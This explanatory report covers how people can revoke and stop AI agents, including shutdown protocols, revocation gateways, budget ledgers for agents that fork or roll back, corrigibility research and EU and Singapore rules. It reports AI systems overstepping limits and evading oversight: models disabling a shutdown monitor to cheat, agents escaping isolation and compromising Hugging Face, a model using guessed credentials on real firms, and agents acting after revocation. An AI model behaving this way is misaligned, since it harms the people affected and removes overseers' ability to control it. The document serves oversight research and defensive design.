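The search can continue only if the system explicitly moves it to Ben's authority. The system checks that Ben's grant is current and sufficient and makes the authorisation decision again. It then switches the search from Ana's authority to Ben's in a single step, without changing the remaining work or allowing it any wider effects. A single-use receipt records the switch. Subagents working on the search don't move with it automatically. If the search had needed authority from both Ana and Ben, it would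 have to stop because there would be no other authority to move it to.

These rules prevent the agent from using Ana's old authority under a new label. But they also let the agent continue, in Ben's name, a search that Ana wanted to stop, and the protocol doesn't require anyone to ask him. Whether the search can move to Ben's authority depends entirely on how the company has written his grant. It can move if the grant covers any reading of the database, but not if the grant covers only his monthly report, and both of them would probably want the move to fail. Ben's report is unaffected either way, because it was already running under his authority.

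### What the proof covers

Zhu and Wang prove that, under nine assumptions, the protocol never returns "stopped" while Ana's old authority can still cause a new effect at a listed service, or while an accepted action that still matters lacks a receipt. The order in which statements arrive makes no difference. Crashes and replayed messages can't restore epoch 4, or change another verdict to "stopped" without new evidence. Ana's certificate remains valid if someone unconnected to this work later stops their own agents.

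Two further assumptions ensure that the protocol eventually reaches "stopped". Roughly, every service must eventually respond, and a finite amount of old work must finish, move to other authority or end in some other recorded way. If these assumptions fail, the protocol is still safe but may not give a definite answer.

Some of the nine safety assumptions can be met with ordinary engineering, such as signatures that nobody can forge and records that survive a crash. Others are much harder to meet. Every effect must pass through a listed service that enforces its barrier. Every task, credential and message needs an accurate record of whose authority it uses. Services must also accurately report what they have accepted.

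When the protocol detects a problem, such as a listed service that can't set a barrier or a task whose origin is unclear, it returns "cannot tell". But if the purchasing agent can pay through a service that nobody put on the list, the protocol can have all the evidence it requires and return "stopped" while the agent goes on paying. A payment service that lies in its signed statement could cause the same error. Khan's gate has a similar weakness with forgotten tools, but this protocol's list has to cover several companies.

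### Seventeen cases and 44 altered records

Zhu and Wang built a working version of the protocol and specified the correct outcome for each of 17 test cases. Seven of them tested whether an effect under old authority could still happen after an attempt to stop it:

| What the system did | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted |
| Retired the epoch without setting a barrier | 1 | Accepted |
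| Retired the epoch and set a barrier | 2 | Refused |
| Did both, then restarted | 1 | Refused |
| Did both while another process still held old data | 1 | Refused |

In the first three rows, a worker had scheduled the same kind of effect before anyone intervened, so the barrier explains the difference. The other ten cases included missing evidence, messages in transit, and moving work to another root. In one of them, the system accepted one action before the order and another between the order and the barrier, and it reached "stopped" only after both had receipts. All 17 cases ended as specified.

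A separately written checker then examined the records of the 17 cases and reached the same result for each one. Zhu and Wang also gave it 44 records that they had altered, for example to show a message being sent after an order like Ana's. The checker rejected all 44, even though Zhu and Wang had recalculated the digital fingerprints each time so that no mismatch would reveal the change.

A suite like this is good at finding mistakes in a program, and it shows that the barrier does what the theory requires in these cases. But the same researchers wrote the protocol, the cases and the checker, so a situation they overlooked would probably be missing from all three. The tests also ran locally with harmless stand-ins for real effects, so they don't establish that any payment service or agent protocol can supply the necessary evidence, or how long a verdict would take across several companies.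 The mathematical proof covers far more situations than the tests, but only where its assumptions hold.

### A revocation that arrived and did nothing

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested a related failure with real software on 16 cloud machines. They studied tool gateways, which are enforcement points that agents' calls pass through on the way to a tool. An identity server sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver passed it on to four gateways. The path has six stages:

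| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed message |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the message |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the agent and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred through any gateway during a set period |

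The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation, so the sender received no sign of a problem. But of 225 calls that the gateways should have refused, 112 went through and changed a file or a database. This happened in all 30 repetitions, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused all 225 calls.

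The 112 calls were exactly those assigned to the four isolated gateways, so the result doesn't estimate how often revocations fail in practice. It shows that a system can complete stages C0 to C3 and still leave half its gateways open. Liu and colleagues prove the general point with an argument much like the one about opaque services. Two systems can have identical records up to C3 while only one has a gateway that missed the message.

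Another test used an AI agent that chose its own actions, running on GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. In 20 runs with a working revocation, the agent made 31 further calls after being revoked, and the gateways refused them all. In 20 runs where the revocation reached the receivers but wasn't enforced, it made 344 further calls. All of them went through, and 145 changed something. The agent completed few of its tasks, so these figures show what it attempted after revocation, not how well it worked.

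A standard retry may not repair the fault, because the sender won't resend a message that the receiver has acknowledged. Liu and colleagues suggest that missing gateway receipts could trigger the repair instead. In their simulations, an extra repair path greatly reduced the number of calls wrongly allowed, but it exceeded their message limit when half of the deliveries failed.

Their monitor has four verdicts: complete, partial, indeterminate and violated. A violation stays on record even if the missing receipt arrives later. "Complete" is a narrower finding than Zhu and Wang's "stopped", because it covers only a fixed set of gateways and calls during a set period, and doesn't account for messages between services or work that Ben has authorised. But it relies on direct observation of files and databases, so it can expose a gateway that wrongly reports having stopped the agent.

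The two approaches could also give different results for Ana's €900 payment. Zhu and Wang would accept it with a receipt, because the service committed to it before the barrier. A monitor that watched her bank account overnight would probably record a violation. For payments, it seems best to use the protocol to find work that is still live, and to observe the account independently to check that the services' statements are true.

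### Stopping is not undoing

Effects from before the barriers remain in place after a verdict of "stopped", and the job may not be in a sensible state. For example, the purchasing agent may have paid a deposit without confirming the delivery date.

Zhu and Wang treat any repair as separate work that needs its own authority. They compare it to sagas, a database technique from 1987 in which a long transaction undoes its finished steps with further actions. A refund is one such action, and the supplier may refuse it.

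Revocation can make repairs harder, because the purchasing agent has lost the permission it needs to request a refund. Restoring that permission would be risky if Ana revoked it because the agent misbehaved. She could instead authorise a different agent under epoch 5 and limit it to cancelling or seeking refunds for the payments listed in the receipts. If the payment service accepts cancellations until midnight, that agent might still save the €900.

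## Agents that create, copy or replace other agents

Unlike Ana's agents so far, some agents rewrite their own code, run copies of themselves or hand over to a newer version. Each step can create authority that no human granted. Zhu and Wang, who also wrote the shutdown protocol, address this in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (October 2026). They call each version or copy of an agent a generation, and their protocol limits what all the generations descended from one grant can do together.

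### How copies multiply authority

Suppose Ana lets the purchasing agent spend €1,000 on furniture. After spending €250, it forks into two new copies that take over its work. If each copy inherits the full €1,000 limit, total spending can reach €2,250. A system that checks each copy separately would miss this, because neither copy has more authority than the original had, which satisfies attenuation.

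Replacing an agent can have a similar effect by accident. An update may start the new version before shutting down the old one. If the computer crashes between the two steps, both versions can pay suppliers.

A rollback restores an earlier version of an agent, usually because the newer one is faulty. If the system restores the old credentials and spending record along with the code, the agent regains budget it has already spent, and may also regain a permission that Ana has since revoked.

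Copies can also combine permissions that were harmless separately. For example, the original agent might be allowed to send order details to suppliers and bank details to the bank. If the system records only that one copy may read bank details and another may write to suppliers, the two together could send bank details to a supplier, which nobody authorised. Zhu and Wang therefore define a permission as a complete action, including the data it uses and where the data goes. This safeguard depends on accurate records of where data came from. If a copy could relabel bank details as order details, it could still send them to a supplier.

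### One budget for all generations

In the protocol, a ledger outside the agents records every generation, and an enforcement point checks the ledger before allowing an action. Each generation's identity depends on its code and settings, its parent, Ana's grant and a serial number that the ledger never reuses. Even an exact copy is therefore a new generation and inherits nothing automatically. For each grant, the ledger enforces this limit:

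money spent by all generations + money available to active generations ≤ original grant

The table follows Ana's €1,000 through a fork and a rollback. Every row adds up to €1,000.

| Event | Spent in total | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana makes the grant | €0 | €1,000 | – | – | – |
| Generation 1 buys a desk | €250 | €750 | – | – | – |
| Generation 1 forks | €250 | Retired | €500 | €250 | – |
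| Generation 2 buys more desks | €650 | Retired | €100 | €250 | – |
| Generation 2 proves faulty, and the system restores generation 1's code | €650 | Retired | Retired | €250 | €100 |

Generation 4 runs the same code as generation 1, but it replaces generation 2 and can have only what generation 2 had left. If the rollback had restored the original €1,000 budget, total spending could have reached €1,900.

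The ledger retires the old generation and activates its successors in a single step. Before an ordinary replacement, it also reserves the remaining budget for the new generation and blocks new payments from the old one. A fork always retires the parent, so an agent that creates a helper must itself continue as one of two new generations.

Zhu and Wang's built version allows only one active generation to hold a given permission. The fork in the table therefore has to divide the work, for example by letting generation 2 buy desks and generation 3 buy chairs. Giving two copies the same general permission to buy furniture would break the rule. The mathematical model could allow this by counting how many agents hold each permission.

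Each generation also carries a list of its ancestors. Retiring an ancestor doesn't affect its descendants, but revoking it revokes them too. Suppose Ana revokes generation 1, which stopped running long ago. Enforcement points will refuse generations 3 and 4 at their next request, even if one of them was offline when she gave the order.

If Ana then wants the work to continue, all generations in the old family must be inactive, and she needs a new grant from outside that family. A separate ceiling limits the authority that active generations can hold at any one time, whichever grant it comes from. The ceiling doesn't limit total spending across successive grants, so whoever can issue new grants can still authorise another €1,000.

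### The proofs and tests

Zhu and Wang prove, under ten assumptions, that forks and rollbacks never raise the total above the grant, that a replacement never leaves two versions active, and that no descendant of a revoked generation can start a new action. They also prove that an agent can't approve its own successor. Approval must come from a party that the successor's proposer doesn't control, though that party could be another program. Like Ibrahim and Li's proof, these proofs don't show that a human can always order a revocation.

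The tests used 32 cases. In 24 of them, one agent changed its code, model, memory rules or another component, and the other eight involved replacement, forking, revocation or rollback. The protocol should have allowed 14 cases and refused 18. The researchers compared it with simplified versions of four other rules:

| Rule | Correct decisions | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| An agent keeps its permissions while its session lasts | 14 | Allowed all 18 violations |
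| Any change requires new authorisation | 18 | Refused all 14 legitimate changes |
| Each generation must stay within its parent's limits | 29 | Allowed a copied budget and two misuses of inherited authority |
| Revocation follows the chain of delegations | 23 | Nine, including cases of rollback and overlapping versions |
| The full protocol | 32 | None |

Checking each generation against its parent scores almost as well as the full protocol, but only because most of the cases involve a single change to one agent. This check made three mistakes, all in the eight cases about relations between generations. The same researchers chose the cases and wrote the simplified rules, so the scores don't estimate how often these rules would fail in practice.

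To test replacement, Zhu and Wang crashed the program at 16 different points. After 12 of the crashes only the old version was active, and after the other four only the new version was.

They also connected the protocol to OurArk, a public system whose agents create descendants with their own copies of the code, and to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a public coding agent that modifies itself. In both tests, the ledger transferred authority to a changed descendant, allowed its action and rejected the same action by its predecessor. The Darwin Gödel Machine test used one edit prepared in advance, not the system's full self-improvement process. The prototype also doesn't verify the identity of whoever sends a command, which a real system would have to do.

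### Delegation that no graph records

The proofs assume that the ledger lists every generation before it becomes active. But agents can pass on authority without creating a record, by sharing a credential or carrying out requests for somebody else.

If the data agent shares its credential with a helper, the delegation graph shows one agent where there are two. Ana can stop both by revoking the credential, but she can't stop only the helper, and any damage the helper does will appear in the records as the data agent's work.

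Relayed requests cause a different problem. If Ana revokes the reporting agent's access to the database, that agent may still get the data by asking the data agent for it. A program that calculates who should lose access, as *VERA* does, could give the right answer for the recorded graph and still miss this.

Karp argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that forbidding delegation, or limiting the length of a chain, encourages practices that make revocation harder. Suppose an agent at the end of the permitted chain can read and change a database, and needs to run a search using a program it doesn't fully trust. Giving the program read-only permission would make the chain too long, so the agent may hand over its own credential, which also lets the program change the database. A three-step limit that works now can also fail later if a partner company adds a security check that needs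 a fourth step.

Karp would instead attach a request, such as "only delegate according to this policy", and let people depart from it if they give a reason. The system would log each exception. He bases this on years of consulting and on the view that most people follow a policy unless it stops them doing their job. Agents under pressure to finish a task may behave similarly, though a company can restrict software more tightly than employees. An agent that never holds a reusable credential can't share one, but it can still relay requests.

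Permitting delegation is probably right, but a log of exceptions isn't enough for revocation. If Ana orders a stop before anyone has logged a new agent, her order may not reach it. The system should therefore make delegation easy but require each new agent to be registered before it can act. Services could enforce this by refusing any agent that isn't in the ledger.

Registration wouldn't reveal a helper that acts only by sending requests through a registered agent. But each of the helper's actions would count against that agent's budget, and Ana could end the helper's access by revoking the agent's permissions. She would have no way to stop only the helper.

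### Agents that keep their successors correctable

Keeping a ledger requires no assumption about what an agent wants. Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has approached the same problem through the agent's motives. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. One requirement is that any new agents it creates also be corrigible. Otherwise, an agent could obey every shutdown order while the subagents it had built kept working.

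They showed that one promising design fails this requirement. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected score, and it uses one score for normal operation and another for shutdown. To make the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the shutdown button, the designers add a correction to the shutdown score equal to the expected normal score minus the expected shutdown score. The agent then expects the same total either way.

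Suppose this agent is writing software to control building machinery, and making the machines obey the shutdown button takes a little extra work:

| Software | Normal score | Shutdown score | Correction | Total after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines ignore the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Machines obey the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores the button because it gains one point and the correction cancels the loss of 1,000. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the loss. If the agent were instead told to preserve the shutdown button above all else, it might spend most of its resources checking the button repeatedly.

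Later designs do better, though each has conditions. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a design that gives the agent a reason to avoid building incorrigible subagents but no reason to keep the human properly informed. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that its agent would meet the requirement for both subagents and successors if several conditions hold, including some about how the agent is physically built.

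In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) scores each action by how well it would turn out if the agent could refuse all correction, then adds a small bonus for accepting correction, so the agent gains nothing by resisting. To extend this to subagents, Hudson calculates the score as if the agent could also refuse correction on their behalf, and subtracts a penalty, larger than any possible gain, for creating incorrigible agents.

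Soares and colleagues warned that an agent would look for ways around such penalties, for example by building something that didn't quite fit the definition of an incorrigible agent. Hudson's scoring reduces this motive because a corrigible subagent is now just as useful to the agent. But the proof assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson suggests approximating this list, for now, with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That approximation would not cover starting an existing incorrigible program.

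In one of Hudson's experiments, three language models could disable a monitor that would shut them down for cheating on coding tasks. On average they disabled it 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% of the time with the transformed one. None of the experiments involved creating subagents, so they don't test the extension.

### What Nayebi proves about self-spawning agents

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five goals in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The weights on the goals ensure that success at the task can't make up for failing to wait for approval.

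Nayebi's main theorem covers agents that create further agents over many rounds. It gives an upper bound on the probability that such an agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, even if it has learned its goals imperfectly. The theorem doesn't prove that the agent would choose to build corrigible subagents, because Nayebi defines creating an agent so that the new one automatically receives the same five goals.

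The limit also weakens quickly over time. If γ measures how much the agent values a reward one round later, the limit for T rounds is the limit for the first round multiplied by:

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

If the agent values the next round's reward at 90% of this round's, the multiplier for 100 rounds is about 339,000. The guarantee would then be useful only if the errors in the agent's goals and planning were tiny.

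An attacker might also overwrite an agent's goals. Nayebi proves that no program can correctly decide, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever behave incorrigibly. The proof uses an agent that runs another program and misbehaves only if that program finishes. Predicting whether the agent will misbehave therefore requires predicting whether the other program will finish, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible in general.

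Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible because a tester can simulate them many times. But an agent passes the test in Nayebi's proof if its estimated rate of misbehaviour is below a quarter, so an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten could pass. A practical test would need a much stricter threshold.

Revocation avoids the problem of prediction. The ledger can refuse generation 4 without anyone knowing what its code would have done.

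### The agent's disposition and enforcement outside it

A corrigible disposition and an external ledger fail in different situations:

| Situation | Corrigible agent | External enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest copies each believe they have €1,000 | Both may spend it | Keeps the total within €1,000 |
| A malicious document takes control of the agent | May no longer be corrigible | Still refuses it once Ana revokes it |
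| A developer forgets to connect a payment tool to the ledger | Stops using the tool when told | Can't block the payments |
| The agent has a chance to copy itself to a rented server | Doesn't do it, or keeps the copy correctable | Can deny the copy registered permissions but can't stop it running |
| The agent could cause harm with a permission that nobody has revoked | May ask first | Allows the action |

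There is now a reported case of the fourth situation. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. They found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had not given the agents any permission that it could revoke. Its own defences stopped them, although the company didn't know where they came from. External enforcement, which didn't rely on the agents' cooperation in either place, therefore failed in the test environment but worked at Hugging Face.

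Perez concludes that where nothing inside an agent can guarantee that it will stop, rules must rely on limits set in advance and on outside controls that work without the agent's cooperation. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could, because a more intelligent agent may get around limits that its designers thought were secure.

Withdrawing permissions should rely first on external enforcement, because people can inspect it and it still works when an agent has been badly trained or hijacked. The agent's disposition matters most for actions that no enforcement point detects, including the creation of unregistered copies.

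Few tests cover both. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) deliberately leaves out the requirement to preserve safety measures and tests only how agents respond to shutdown requests. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) points out that limited tests of individual agents can't guarantee that people can correct the whole system, and that a proper test would need agents that create successors. Ana's company could let the purchasing agent fork several times, revoke the first generation, and check that services refuse every descendant. It would also have to search for copies running outside the ledger, ideally after giving the agent a reason and an opportunity to make one.

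## Public rules and the people who hold the power

A ledger can enforce Ana's order to revoke an agent's permissions, but she must first be entitled to give that order and able to give it in time. European law will soon require some companies to put people in this position. It lets each company decide most practical details, such as who takes over when Ana leaves.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices and lifts, and an AI system in one of these products can also be high-risk. Neither annex covers buying furniture, so Ana's agents almost certainly fall outside these duties.

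Suppose her company also uses an AI system to screen job applicants, which would be high-risk under the Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the Act's rule on human oversight as amended in July 2026. The rule requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to monitor it, override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

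The provider must enable this only "as appropriate and proportionate". It can build the safeguards into the product where technically feasible, or specify measures for the company using the system to carry out. A stop procedure could therefore depend partly on that company's staff and software.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also sets out duties for the company using the system. The company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who needs a director's approval to press the stop button probably lacks the necessary authority. The company must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that, even when used as instructed, the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

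These duties are weaker than a rule that some human must be able to withdraw any permission from any agent. A stop button interrupts a whole system, so the company may be unable to withdraw one permission and leave the rest. The system may also start again later with the same permissions. Article 14 sets no maximum delay for stopping the system, but it does require the system to stop in a safe state, which revocation alone does not. For example, if the screening system halts halfway through a list of applicants, it shouldn't leave the second half marked as rejected.

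### Duties that do not apply yet

The duties for Annex III uses were originally due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The adopted text from the Council of the European Union (2026) sets these dates:

| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
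| Used for a purpose in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because of a product law in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly afterwards |
| Intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even if the system is older and unchanged |

If Ana's company installs a recruitment system in November 2027 and nobody significantly changes its design, the duties may never apply to it. Replacing the system's language model might count as a significant change, which would bring many older agents under the rules.

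### Does the stop duty reach other agents?

Suppose the screening system delegates checks of applicants' qualifications to another company's agent. If a recruiter then presses the stop button, the screening system halts, but the other agent keeps contacting universities about the applicants.

Article 14 doesn't mention delegation. Its stop requirement applies to "the high-risk AI system", so what must stop depends on what counts as part of that system. If a provider sells several agents as a single product, the whole product should stop, including any agents it creates while running. An agent from a different provider looks like a separate system. If that agent is also high-risk, it needs its own stop button, but there may be no single button that stops both systems.

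A wider reading is possible, because oversight has to be effective and the safeguards have to match the system's risks and autonomy. A system is arguably not in a safe state while agents it set to work are still running. But a provider can't build a stop button into somebody else's product. The most reasonable reading is probably that the provider must stop whatever it controls. Its system should then withdraw the permissions it has passed on and notify the agents that hold them, even if it can't guarantee that those agents stop.

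The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and these could settle the question. The amendment lists agentic AI among the technology codes that organisations use when applying to become official assessors of high-risk systems. That code describes what an assessor can examine and doesn't extend the stop duty.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, divide deployments into three tiers according to how much governance the agents share. The last column applies their tiers to a company like Ana's:

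| Tier | Who governs the agents | How the company can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs them all | It can revoke any permission itself |
| Federated governance | Several organisations follow agreed rules | It needs its partners to act on its revocations |
| Open environments | No central authority | It can stop its own agents and refuse requests from others |

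A company should therefore work out which tier it is in before it lets an agent delegate. In the federated tier, a contract could require partners to enforce a revocation within a minute and send proof. In an open environment, the company may not know whom to ask to enforce one.

People outside the arrangement have even less control. Joana Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports Google's statement that a Gemini model accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. According to Google, the model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the test's scope. Article 14 would not have helped those companies, because it gives the stop button to the people overseeing a system, not the people it affects. The companies could disable the credentials, but only after discovering that someone had used them.

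### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written non-binding guidance specifically for AI agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is now in version 1.5. The government's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as guidance that recommends measures to organisations.

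The framework covers practical problems that Article 14 leaves open. It warns of "agent sprawl", in which a company creates agents faster than anyone can track them, and recommends giving agents their own identities and credentials. It also advises companies to enforce human approval through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. Khan's SoundGate follows the same principle.

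IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. It recommends requiring human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions, and regularly checking that reviewers are still paying attention. Companies can monitor how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond, since a reviewer who approves every request within two seconds probably isn't reading them.

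In one of the framework's case studies, the software company Dayos scored each type of IT request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles 60% of requests by itself. For another 30%, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions.

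Keeping agents from changing permissions is sensible, since an agent that can change them might restore its own. But Dayos puts access requests in the fully automated group, reasoning that every action in that group is reversible. Withdrawing access is easy, but it doesn't undo the disclosure of confidential data that a person has already read. Reviewers check only a sample of the automated decisions, in biweekly audits.

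The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also working on how organisations should identify and authorise AI agents, but its guidance doesn't bind private companies unless a law, regulator or contract adopts it. Of these three sets of rules, only the EU's will create a general legal duty to provide a stop control, and only for high-risk systems.

### Who in a company can be the root

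The €5,000 that Ana's agents spend belongs to her company, and she can authorise spending because of her job. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu write that a person may have authority through a role, a contract, a legal instrument or a relationship such as parenthood, and an organisation may have it by statute or agreement. An automated system can only exercise authority that somebody else has given it.

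The root of a company's delegation graph is therefore best treated as a role held by a named person. If the root is only a role, such as "head of facilities", the post may be vacant when somebody needs to stop an agent, and if it is only a person, the agents' authority depends on an employee who may leave.

When Ana leaves, the company could let her agents continue, stop them all, or transfer them to a successor. Letting them continue is the most dangerous choice, because they would keep spending money with nobody responsible for them. Stopping them all is safe for an agent that handles furniture but not for one that pays salaries.

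A transfer works best if it happens before Ana leaves. Her successor should receive a list of the agents, their permissions and any unfinished work, and then choose which grants to renew. Renewing them one by one takes time, but it lets the company remove permissions nobody needs any more. Any grant the successor doesn't renew by a set date should expire. If Ana leaves without warning, a deputy can hold the role in the meantime, with power to stop her agents but not to give them new permissions.

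A deputy should have this power from the start. Otherwise, the deputy might spend the first hour of an emergency proving that Ana is absent. The company should also test the arrangement by asking the deputy to stop a harmless agent while Ana is on holiday.

### When the owner cannot respond

Agency law has rules for a principal who loses capacity, but most software never checks. Under the five-state scale that Bucci and colleagues propose, Ana's condition determines which instructions count:

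| Ana's state | What her agents may do |
|---|---|
| Normal | Follow her current instructions |
| Temporarily unavailable | Continue with what she has already authorised |
| Impaired | Take only the actions she approved in advance for this state, while new instructions wait |
| Unresponsive | Act under the authority of a person she named in advance |
| Permanently incapacitated | Act under that authority, following her recorded wishes |

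The check applies to every person in a chain. If Ana authorises Ben and he authorises an agent, the delegation is no longer valid once Ben can't supervise the agent, even if Ana is in good health.

Bucci and colleagues propose that the system hold back new instructions from an impaired person. That makes sense for an instruction to transfer savings, but read literally, the rule also holds back an order to stop, which is a serious gap. If the system wrongly classified Ana as impaired, she would lose the power to revoke permissions just when she might want to stop the system that had misjudged her. The rule should exempt stop orders because they give an agent no new authority. If stopping an agent could do harm, as with one that orders her medicines, her order could pause it and alert the person she named.

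When the person who can revoke permissions is temporarily unavailable, the agents carry on and control doesn't pass to anyone else. If Ana is on a ten-hour flight without internet access, nobody can stop the agents unless a deputy already has that power.

It is also unclear how a system would know which state applies. Bucci and colleagues suggest checking whether Ana is present, how quickly she responds and whether her behaviour matches her usual pattern, among other signs. This would require close monitoring, and a holiday could look like an illness. They leave open who should have the authority to decide. In a company, deputies with permanent stop powers make most of this unnecessary, since they can act without anyone first determining Ana's state. The five states seem more useful for personal agents, whose owners often have no colleague to take over.

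### How many companies can cut off an agent?

In November 2026, the survey platform Gather surveyed 214 leaders for NewCore about their companies' AI agents. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* that two out of three couldn't cut off an agent's access in a single step.

One reason is that agents often sign in with the credentials of the person they work for, which most of the companies allow. If Ana's agent uses her account, disabling the account stops the agent but also locks her out. Most companies also use at least three sign-in methods, so the same agent can have a different identity in each system, and anyone trying to stop it has to find all of those identities.

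Companies with a named owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to be able to cut off an agent in a single step. That doesn't prove that naming owners makes revocation easier, because well-organised companies may do both. NewCore's chief executive, Zohar Along, argues that the owner's name should be part of the agent's identity in the system that issues its credentials, rather than in a spreadsheet that goes out of date the day the owner leaves. If the system continuously enforced his rule of "no owner, no credential," an agent whose owner had left would lose its credentials until somebody took responsibility for it.

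Companies may also overestimate how much they know about their agents. Most of the leaders were confident they could list every agent in their company, but six in ten of these confident leaders had found an unapproved or unknown one in the past year. Half of all the leaders named at least one action that they thought should require approval but that agents could take without it.

These are survey answers, not tests of real systems, and the sponsor may benefit from the impression that companies need better controls. Counting steps is also a rough measure, since a company that completes three steps in a minute is safer than one whose single button leaves a credential active. But people tend to overstate their own company's readiness, so the true share that can reliably stop an agent may be lower than one in three.

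### One supervisor and thousands of agents

Critics of human control point out that no one can supervise thousands of fast agents. Suppose a company has 2,000 agents, each taking 100 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review an action. Reviewing everything would take nearly 1,700 people working without a break. Asking for approval too often also backfires because, as Bucci and colleagues note, people tend to grant broad permissions just to stop the interruptions.

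The objection is right about supervision, but a root can revoke permissions without watching every action. If the permissions of 2,000 agents all depend on her grants, she can stop them with one order. A fast agent may do most of the damage before she notices anything wrong, though, so it makes sense to let software stop an agent first and ask her afterwards.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested one such trigger, a canary credential. This is a fake password or key that no legitimate user should need, so a system can treat any attempt to use it as a sign of an intruder. Ghifiardi built a mock database service with a page that leaked a real key, and then tried three versions of it against an attacking agent running on a small language model. Each version faced 20 attacks:

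| Version of the service | Attacks that copied the protected records | Attacks in which the trigger revoked access |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Leak closed | 0 | 0 |
| Leak closed, with a canary credential in its place | 0 | 19 |

Closing the leak was enough to prevent all the thefts. The trigger identified the attacking agent and cut it off, which would matter if the agent could look for another weakness. In a separate test on Google's cloud, the service refused an attacker's valid credential within about 0.3 seconds of the attacker logging in to a decoy. A legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests.

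The trigger also caught a legitimate agent. Ghifiardi ran this agent, which already had the correct key in its instructions, alongside a group of attacking agents. The legitimate agent opened the page with the fake key, used that key instead of its own, and lost its access. In another run with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the fake key and didn't use it. With one run of each kind and such small models, the experiment shows that this mistake can happen but not how often.

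The trigger may have been right. The agent worked for a legitimate user, but it had tried to use a credential nobody had given it. Ana might well want to stop a purchasing agent that found a colleague's password and tried it. She would probably not want to lose the agent permanently, because the fault may lie in its instructions.

Even rare errors add up across many agents. If a trigger wrongly stops each agent on one day in a thousand, a company with 2,000 agents will average two wrongful stops a day. If attackers take over one of its agents every 50 days, it will see about 100 false alarms for each real attack, and staff may start restoring access without looking into the cause.

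Ghifiardi therefore recommends narrow and reversible responses, such as the 15-minute revocation in the experiments. Stopping only the agent that set off the alarm also lets the others keep working. But a revocation that expires automatically gives a real attacker another chance after 15 minutes without a human's approval. That may be acceptable for permission to read public web pages, but permission to make payments should stay revoked until a person restores it, and the company needs enough staff to answer these alarms quickly.

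Automatic triggers can add to a human's power to revoke permissions but can't replace it, because a trigger responds only to the signs its designers thought of. Ana may want to stop an agent because she has changed her mind about the furniture.

### Power over every agent

If one person can stop every agent, anyone who steals that person's account can shut down the business. This objection applies to the strictest version of the rule, in which one particular human has power over everything. The basic version requires only that somebody can revoke each permission, so a company can divide the power:

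| Who can stop an agent | What a thief can do with one stolen account | If one holder is unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| One person for the whole company | Stop every agent | Nobody can stop any agent |
| One person in each department | Stop that department's agents | Nobody can stop that department's agents |
| Either of two people in each department | Stop that department's agents | The other can stop them |
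| Any of several people for the whole company | Stop every agent | The others can stop them |
| Two people for the whole company, who must agree | Stop nothing | Nobody can stop any agent |

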